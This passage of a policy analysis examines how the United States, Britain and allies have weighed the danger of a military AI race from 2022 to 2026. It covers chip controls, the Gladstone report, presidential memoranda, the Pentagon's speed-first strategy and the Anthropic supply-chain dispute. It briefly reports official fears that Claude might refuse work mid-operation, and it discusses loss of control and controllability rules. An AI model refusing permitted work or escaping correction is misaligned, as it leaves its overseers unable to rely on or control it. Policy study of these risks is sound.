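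The commission could only advise, but the government followed some of its advice. In the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States committed to keeping a person "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and it made a related statement with China in 2024.

### Chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machinery for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce such chips. The first rules covered chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. The department restricted those versions too in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need.

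Officials defended the controls as a way to reduce the risk of losing. The department argued that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, and carry out surveillance and repression. Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. He later described the controls as narrow and denied that they were a blockade of Chinese technology.

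This is a serious argument, because chips are one of the few inputs to AI that a government can count and stop at a border, and few governments would knowingly supply an adversary's army.

Critics reply that the controls also feed the race. Chinese leaders could see that a rival was able to cut off their access to a vital technology, which gave them a strong reason to build their own chip industry and to treat AI as a contest. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of trying to preserve its technological hegemony. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned in 2023 that China would make its own chips if it could not buy American ones, though his company also stood to lose sales. In May 2024 China set up its largest state chip fund yet, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But it had set up its first such fund in 2014, so the controls cannot fully explain China's effort to build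 a chip industry.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if all the teams know one another's strength, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Export controls may increase both the lead and the enmity. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. With a small enough rise in enmity, the same controls would make the leader safer. A real country would also have to choose to use its larger lead for safety, and the export rules did not require American companies to do so.

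### The Gladstone report

The bluntest warning about an AI race came from a State Department contractor. In October 2022 the department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, asked for bids to write a report that would help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, won the $250,000 contract and delivered 247 pages in February 2024, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

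*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the report's summary, describes companies racing to reach AGI first at the expense of safety and security, and countries that may then race to acquire the means to build advanced AI of their own. It warns that unless governments manage this competition carefully, it could set off "an AGI arms race" and make war, escalation and accidents on the scale of weapons of mass destruction more likely.

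Gladstone's main proposal was a legal limit on the computing power used to train AI models. Congress would ban training above a threshold set by a new agency. The agency might at first set it just above the level used for GPT-4, which was then one of the most capable models. Developers would need a licence for somewhat smaller models. In the full report, Gladstone argued that the ban might "moderate race dynamics between all AI developers". Later steps included safeguards in international law and an international agency to verify that countries respected them.

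Harris and colleagues also wanted controls on chips, but mainly to gain time for regulation. They measured that time as how long somebody starting from scratch would need to match the best existing AI. In their example, regulators would aim to keep it at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. They acknowledged that excessive regulation could strengthen foreign chip industries, and that the United States could lose its influence over the supply chain as a result.

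Some of the report's evidence was weak. Gladstone asked experts at leading AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. Gladstone called these estimates informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, although that does not disprove odds of this size.

The State Department distanced itself from the report. The first page has a notice that the report's views are not those of the department or the government, and the department did not answer Time's requests for comment. In *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Egan reported for CNN that an official confirmed the department had commissioned the study but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson responded by praising Biden's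 2023 executive order on AI.

Such notices are routine on contractors' reports, so this one is little evidence that officials disagreed. What happened to the recommendations is more informative. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban. American policy at the time imposed extra monitoring and regulatory requirements above certain computing thresholds but did not make any training illegal. The department would not say whether the bureau had added AI to its list of risks.

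Gladstone's founders also said that many officials at their earlier briefings, which began in 2021, agreed that the risks were significant but told them that dealing with those risks was another team or department's job. The founders were selling their advice. If their account is accurate, awareness of the danger was fairly common, but hardly anyone had the job of reducing it.

### Memorandum 25

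On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which gave many agencies specific duties. The memorandum, published by the White House as *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is mainly about the risk of the United States falling behind. It warns that without "responsible speed", the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise* reported that Sullivan presented it as a strategy for both harnessing AI's power and managing its risks.

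The memorandum lists nine kinds of risk from the government's own use of AI, including physical danger, privacy harms and poor performance. The list mentions foreign competitors only as possible saboteurs or thieves, and the public text never presents competition as a reason Americans might become careless. The memorandum also ordered a study of American companies' competitive advantages and the threats to them, but the study would show only who was ahead.

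One instruction does show concern about how other states might react. It required agencies to plan secret tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and to ensure that nobody "misconstrued" those tests as work on such weapons. Officials therefore understood that another government might mistake a defensive step for an offensive one, but they did not apply this reasoning to the AI race itself.

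The memorandum required the government's AI Safety Institute to seek early access to at least two frontier AI models within 180 days, but companies could refuse. Its tests would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, malicious behaviour without human direction, and the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. If the institute found a serious danger, it could recommend a remedy to the developer, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay a release.

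Biden also gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international rules on AI, including "guidance on engaging with competitors". This instruction came closest to making an agency responsible for the race, although it did not mention racing.

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the firmest limits and prohibited nine kinds of use. Agencies could not let AI estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervision. They also could not remove a person from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it covered informing the decision, this rule went further than the commission's proposed declaration, which covered only the authority to launch.

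For other uses with serious consequences, agencies had to test a system in realistic conditions and abandon it unless the tests showed that it worked and that its risks were under control. But agencies could grant waivers, and the framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that neither document placed significant new restrictions on these weapons.

These safeguards also had a competitive purpose. Axios (2024) quoted the argument that unclear rules would lead agencies to experiment less and adopt less AI. On this view, a few firm prohibitions would let officials move faster in other areas. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the framework weaker evidence that the government would slow down to reduce the risk of racing. The Trump administration has since replaced the memorandum.

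### Results on the four tests

| | Names the risk of racing? | Studies it? | Gives someone the task? | Accepts a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, only accidents | No | Only for accidents | Some delay for reviews |
| 2020 principles | No | No | Only for accidents, in general terms | Some testing |
| NSCAI report | Partly, most clearly for nuclear weapons | Partly | Recommends it | Recommends limits on nuclear automation, opposes a ban on autonomous weapons |
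| Chip export controls | No | No | No | Lost sales, in order to keep a lead |
| Gladstone report | Yes | Yes | Recommends it | Recommends a ban on training the largest models |
| Memorandum 25 | Not in the public text | No | Partly, through diplomacy | A few prohibited uses |

The two texts that addressed racing most directly came from an advisory commission and a contractor, and neither could give orders. Officials who could give orders used that power to prevent accidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, where commanders have their own reasons for caution. None of them ordered a company or weapons programme to slow down because competition was making it careless. The secret annex to Memorandum 25 may go further, but the only subject the public text names for it is "countering adversary use of AI".

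## How has the United States weighed the danger since 2025?

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later, he made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. His officials have since treated the race mostly as something to win. They still recognise that AI can fail, and several of their orders call for testing and control, but they write much less about how haste might weaken them.

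The White House set out the direction of its AI policy in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan compares the competition to the space race and calls for fewer regulations, more data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to rely on where lives are at stake. It recommends research on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and tests of the most capable models for threats to national security. The plan locates the dangers in the technology and in adversaries, and treats competition mainly as a reason to hurry.

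### "Speed wins"

On 9 January, the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so the loss of control that Rendall and colleagues fear would be an extreme alignment failure. Hegseth may have meant something looser, such as a poor fit between a model and its task. Whichever he meant, he acknowledged that speed would put flawed systems into use and decided that the United States should accept them, but he did not estimate either risk.

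Seven "pace-setting projects" were to show the new speed. One would give commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Another would turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". A third would develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth's judgement about risk is easy to defend for the first project, because a year's delay in getting an office assistant would be a real loss and most of its mistakes would do little harm. The strategy applies the same judgement to the third project, where it is much harder to defend.

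Several of his orders turned the principle into routine:

- The forces should have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and the Pentagon should make this a main criterion when it buys AI.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly, with authority to waive any requirement that is not set by statute.
- The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would rank projects by speed and impact, and report on them every month.
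- Contracts for AI services would have to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

Hegseth listed obstacles in testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He went further in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". Militaries discover operational risks through testing, so an official who treats testing as a risk has little incentive to ask for more of it. The strategy's measures of success provide little incentive either, since they cover how fast systems reach the forces, how much people use them and what they contribute to missions. The public text does not require anyone to count accidents or failed tests, though a classified annex may.

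On a literal reading of its power, the board could waive parts of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, because the directive is a departmental rule and not a law. But Hegseth did not mention the directive, and the senior officials who review autonomous weapons outrank most of the people who would request a waiver.

In a passage on designing systems with replaceable parts, he referred to "the AI arms race", whose existence Michael Griffin had denied in 2018.

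Hegseth applied the same approach to defences against drones in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his instructions: commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Officials don't have to explain approvals in the same way, which makes approval the easier choice. The case for hurrying is stronger here than in most of the January strategy, because drones are already killing soldiers and bases without defences remain exposed during a review. Hegseth also said that buying or delivering a system would not count as success unless operators could use it lawfully and safely.

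### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's Memorandum 25 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and for dangerous dependence on single suppliers. He based the policy on four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and obtain the most advanced models without delay.
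- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products will not do.
- **Assurance:** AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies should test it.
- **Accountability:** commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for its lawful use and for protecting civil liberties.

The third pillar contains most of the remaining official caution. Trump defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The government would not need these definitions if it thought AI would always obey. He told agencies to prioritise research on both, and asked for standard testing methods within 120 days and a plan for a national-security test range, if Congress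 pays for it.

These requirements are weaker than they look. The definition of controllability sets no time limit for corrective action, so a system might meet it even if it acted much faster than an officer could respond. Under the same pillar, Trump also required agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Armed forces have good reason to want this, since an enemy might exploit a supplier's ability to switch a system off. But a developer that notices a dangerous fault in its own model would also need permission before acting.

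Memorandum 11 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The guidance issued with Memorandum 25 included the framework that barred agencies from removing people from critical steps in nuclear decisions. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump ordered a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national-security systems, and either could restore the ban.

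Biden had asked the State Department for guidance on engaging with competitors about AI. Trump instead asked it for a strategy to engage with allies and partners and to share with them what American intelligence learns about threats from foreign AI. His memorandum includes competitors as targets for intelligence collection and does not call for talks with them, though his summits with China's leader, Xi Jinping, are a separate channel.

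The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Commanders therefore have a clear duty to use AI lawfully, but they are also under orders to adopt it quickly.

### An unfinished rewrite of the rules on autonomous weapons

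Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year afterwards. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for modest changes to definitions that nobody could agree on. No revised text appears to have become public since. If Hegseth has signed one, Congress may know before the public does, because a 2023 law requires him to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any change.

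American diplomacy is another hint that the old policy survives. Before a UN conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the United States was still calling for an appropriate level of human judgement, the central phrase of the existing directive, according to an AFP report in NV's *В ООН обсудят введение ограничений и запретов на автономное оружие*.

A week after Trump signed the order for a quick rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about it. He warned of risks to American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

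In response to such concerns, a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This assurance is stronger than the directive's. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that "human judgment over the use of force" does not require a person in the loop. A commander can study the situation and decide to launch a weapon, which may then choose and attack targets without further human input.

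The Pentagon's doctrine is also moving away from the promise. In April 2026 the armed forces revised their targeting guidance without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI does so while a person monitors it. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

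This in effect answers the question Robert Work raised in 2016, by saying that the United States may have to automate if its competitors do. The doctrine recognizes the mechanism that makes an arms race in automation dangerous, but treats it as a forecast to prepare for. It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

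The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. AFP cited analysts as saying that the United States had already used autonomous weapons against Iran in 2026. The two claims may rest on different definitions, which is the problem Tan describes. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces had processed up to 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, anyone approving every target may have little time to do more than confirm a machine's suggestion.

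### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed forces. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of operation, and last added one in 2019. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). He attributed the spread of cheap precision weapons partly to "superintelligence". He apparently meant AI in general, which is how administration officials have used the word since 2026.

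A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to create the Autonomous Warfare Command. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Congress could still obstruct the command. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires a law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues instead that Trump can create the command under his existing powers, though the Senate must confirm its commander and the special budget and purchasing authority Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate's draft defence bill would authorise a similar command, but support in the House looked weak in early December,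 according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Under the November memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress passes nothing.

A single headquarters might make autonomous weapons safer, because army, navy and air force drones sharing airspace are less likely to interfere with one another if somebody is responsible for all of them. But the approved mission is to build unmanned forces rapidly and win "the cost exchange", meaning that American weapons should cost less than what they destroy. The office that plans the command will also influence testing priorities, while a related task force handles both operational testing and deployment. Officials whose success depends on fielding weapons will therefore have a say in how thoroughly the Pentagon tests them.

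### The dispute with Anthropic

The administration's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is the clearest test of which limits on AI it will accept. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic says Claude became the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to news reports, American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

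Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to veto an operation. They asked it to allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to relax some of its rules but refused to allow mass surveillance of people in the United States or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

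On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to immediately stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain, and formally did so four days later.

The government's strongest reason was its fear that Claude might refuse to work in the middle of an operation and that people would die as a result. This had little to do with autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in one. As evidence, the government's lawyers told the court that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The government's side also has a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a software company's terms. That argument is less reassuring because the government is rewriting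 its own limits on autonomous weapons.

The courts have divided over the case, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. A federal court in California blocked the measures in March, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. In August a district court ruled that one of the two laws requires a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority reasoned that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that Claude could be a risk even though its developer meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required a malicious motive.

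Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

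Seventeen former national-security officials, including Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, have sided with Anthropic in a filing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a ban. If they are right, the damage extends to Anthropic's competitors, who now know that they may be banned for refusing a use they consider unsafe. The former officials also warn that the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China, and cite the Pentagon's interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills.

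The dispute also shows that the administration does not always put speed first. It was prepared to give up a leading model, and to make its contractors do the same, because it thought depending on the company's permission was too dangerous. Memorandum 11 later made this general policy by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's principles, with exceptions of up to a year.

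### Is leadership the safest course?

The administration believes that if some country is going to have the best military AI, the world is safer when it is the United States. In Memorandum 11, Trump argued that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", while American forces answer to elected leaders through an unbroken chain of command. He also expects better AI to protect American troops and make attacks more precise, which would spare civilians. Hegseth adds that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". A force that keeps using last year's model may therefore be using a less reliable one.

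These are substantial arguments, because nobody in Washington can make China test its weapons properly, and an American pause that China ignored might leave the more careless side ahead. The critics' best reply is that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, whereas under Hegseth's strategy the United States would use it to go faster. His 30-day deadline would also put each model into service during the "break-in period" that worried Geist and Lohn.

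Rivals will also react to what Washington announces. Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". A Chinese general who reads that has the same reason to hurry that Hegseth gives for speeding up his own forces. China may have been arming itself anyway, as the administration can argue, but American statements should at least avoid making the problem worse. The Korea Times notes that security experts from both countries have called for guardrails on military AI, including its use with nuclear weapons.

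Even if the United States is right to seek the lead in AI, that does not justify cutting tests that protect American soldiers regardless of what China does. Gallego's letter makes this point by putting American troops first among the people at risk. The hard choices are about the last few weeks or months of testing, when a rival's progress could matter, and Hegseth's strategy has no method for deciding how much of that time to keep.

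### The four tests since 2025

The administration partly passes the first test, which is whether it names the risk of racing. Hegseth conceded that haste could mean imperfect alignment, and the targeting doctrine concedes that enemy progress might push people out of decisions. Both statements go further than the public text of Memorandum 25. But Hegseth named the risk to dismiss it. His strategy is good evidence against the idea that officials race only because they haven't been told of the danger.

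On the second test, neither the January strategy nor Memorandum 11 orders a study of how competitors respond to American speed, or of how deadlines affect testing. The intelligence agencies must collect more information about foreign AI, which will help officials judge who is ahead. Scholars at the Pentagon's National Defense University have done some related research that is useful for understanding a race, though not in response to an order. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, argues that the rapid adoption of commercial AI is changing who holds the authority to make decisions.

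The third test is whether anyone has the job of reducing the risk. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a rare review of how the Pentagon follows its own guidelines on responsible AI. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo with six tenets, including continuous monitoring and cooperation with allies on international norms. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different project, from tools that identify targets to tools that process surveillance. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

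Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines. The staffing figures are harder to discount. The division that helps teach the guidelines across the department had permission to hire 10 people in 2023. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the remaining posts. Project Agincourt, by contrast, reports directly to Hegseth and has a deadline. Even a fully staffed division would deal with accidents in American systems, and nobody in it would be assigned to consider how China reacts to them.

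The fourth test is whether the administration has made a sacrifice. It puts resources into testing ranges, research on control and the reviews that remain under Directive 3000.09, but ordinary military self-interest could explain all of these. The largest loss it has knowingly accepted is that of Claude, which it gave up to keep a supplier from restricting its use of AI. It has not publicly delayed or cancelled any weapon out of concern that the race was making its own side careless.

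## Do Britain, the rest of Europe, NATO, Canada and Australia see it differently?

America's allies have less to win from a race to build the most capable AI, because none of them has a domestically owned company as advanced as the American and Chinese leaders. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American firm. Allied governments also fear that they will come to depend on the United States for a technology they cannot do without. That fear would lead them to build more AI at home, even though worry about a race would lead them to want everyone to slow down.

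### Britain's early warnings

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government updated British foreign and defence policy in *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023). It warned that misunderstanding or miscalculation could lead to a large war between major powers, and that this risk had grown substantially over the past decade. A long-term goal was to manage the risk through talks and a new approach to arms control, and the government wanted to include even states that threatened Britain. It also promised to train more specialists in the subject.

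British ministers dealt with AI under a different heading, as one of five priority technologies in their search for a "durable competitive edge". They announced a task force to help Britain compete by building national skill in foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. By November the task force had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests the most capable models for dangers and became ministers' main source of warnings.

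That same month Sunak held the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Some people had told him not to invite China. Sunak (2023) replied in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that a serious safety strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers. Heren reported in *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'* that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse it or lose control of it. The declaration does not mention military AI or competition between states, which probably made it easier for Washington and Beijing to sign.

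British officials went a little further in their papers for the summit. According to City AM's *No10: We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity*, government scientists found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that badly controlled frontier AI could threaten humanity's existence, though they thought it highly unlikely. A discussion paper from the technology ministry described a "race to the bottom", in which developers hurry to build AI, spend too little on safety and cannot adopt strict standards unless their competitors do too. The model by Armstrong and colleagues uses the same reasoning, but the officials applied it to companies rather than countries.

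### A study of how states might react

In March 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office asked RAND Europe how military AI might affect relations between states. Most earlier research had dealt with individual battles or with civilian AI. Black, Eken and colleagues had one month to research and write *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024). They read about 200 sources, chosen from a list of 1,500, and interviewed more than 50 people from governments, the UN, NATO, companies, universities and NGOs.

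Black and colleagues concluded that understanding of the subject was improving, "but from a low base". They thought too much of the debate was about autonomous weapons or AGI and too little about the indirect effects of military AI, which might matter most in the long run. An arms race is one such effect, because it consists of states responding to each other. The most pressing risks they listed included AI's combined effects on the balance between attack and defence, on escalation and on nuclear deterrence, which especially concerned them at a time of growing superpower rivalry. They also included the possible catastrophic dangers of AGI.

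Britain therefore passes the second test, whether a government has studied the risk of racing. The US State Department also passed, with the Gladstone report, but then distanced itself from the result. The British study came from the two ministries that would have to act on it, and RAND refined the framework with them. But it was only a first survey, and its main finding was "deep uncertainty" about what AI would do.

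Black and colleagues recommend that Britain adopt military AI faster, run a sustained effort to restrict or slow adversaries' use of it or make it more expensive, and develop confidence-building measures with competitors such as China. These recommendations can conflict, since a Chinese official who read the second would have less reason to trust a British diplomat carrying out the third. Governments can build up weapons and negotiate at the same time, as Washington and Moscow did for much of the Cold War, but they have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Black and colleagues map the options and leave that decision to ministers.

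A later RAND book chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, more directly addresses the danger an escalating race for advanced AI or AGI poses to international peace. It too recommends combining hard and soft power to manage the competition.

### The defence review and the case for speed

Nine months after RAND published its study, speed had become the main theme of British defence policy. In his foreword to *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (Robertson, Barrons and Hill, 2025), the defence secretary, John Healey, wrote that whoever gets new technology to their forces quickest "will win". The review described a new way of war in which military systems make "decisions at machine-speed". Its overview did not address Robert Work's question about what happens when the other side's machines do the same.

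The British government accepted all 62 recommendations of the Strategic Defence Review. It promised more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network connecting the armed forces' sensors and weapons, by 2027. In *2025 Statement on the Strategic Defence Review*, Healey (2025) also told Parliament that the government would double its investment in autonomous systems before the next election.

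This resembles Pete Hegseth's "speed wins", but Britain was starting from a much slower pace. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) notes that buying anything worth more than £20 million took an average of six and a half years. A ministry that slow can save a lot of time without skipping tests. The article sums up the review's thinking as "tempo dominance", the idea that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins. Learning includes finding out that a weapon does not work, so on a sensible reading the idea requires testing. But if Russia speeds up in response, both countries will have less time to test and neither will have gained an advantage.

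The Ministry of Defence has rules to prevent accidents with AI. A directive of November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, requires testing throughout a system's life and makes senior officers answerable for using AI responsibly. Like the American Directive 3000.09, it assigns people to prevent failures in their own country's systems, but nobody is assigned to monitor how the pace of Britain's military AI work affects other countries.

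### Ministers who described the race and joined it

British ministers were also becoming more enthusiastic about frontier AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In his speech on the change, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he declared that "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", though the institute's scientists would go on studying how AI might undermine human control. That September, in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, Kyle (2025) called AI the century's defining competitive advantage. The danger he saw in a technology race was coming second, and his example was the Soviet attempt to copy American microchips, which he said failed because the Soviets imitated instead of innovating.

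When members of the House of Lords proposed an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, a government minister replied that Britain's best protection was to become a global leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Five days later another minister, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

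Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, came closest to describing an arms race. In April, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) told defence specialists that rivalry between states was driving the technology boom. She said China was spending to catch up and the United States to stay ahead, and that when rival countries glimpse a new technology, "they rush to build it first". She then rejected calls to pause AI as a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests, because other countries would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. In June, the theme of *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* was "winning the race for our future".

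The proposal in the Lords was for an international moratorium, so her objection to a British pause does not apply to it. Her argument does have some force against a pause in Britain alone, which would hardly slow OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory.

Kendall was mainly worried about dependence. By her figures, five companies control 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. She wanted Britain to become an "indispensable partner", with £500 million of public investment in British AI companies and closer work with other middle powers, meaning influential countries that are less powerful than the United States or China. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government was not trying to spend heavily on a frontier language model and would concentrate on fields such as drug discovery and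 computer vision.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Shortly before Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not one of his priorities, even though Washington had just alarmed many foreign specialists by cutting off access to Anthropic's model Fable. In September Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reported that he wanted to copy the way the G20 used small working groups in the 2008 financial crisis to agree on principles for each country to apply.

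On 12 October Narayan, whom Burnham had brought into the Cabinet, gave a speech about preparing for serious incidents. He warned that AI would probably breach Britain's cyber defences, as an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, he told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The government did little to compel them to comply. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that ministers had promised only to consider, explore or look at new measures, and had put "no obligation on AI developers".

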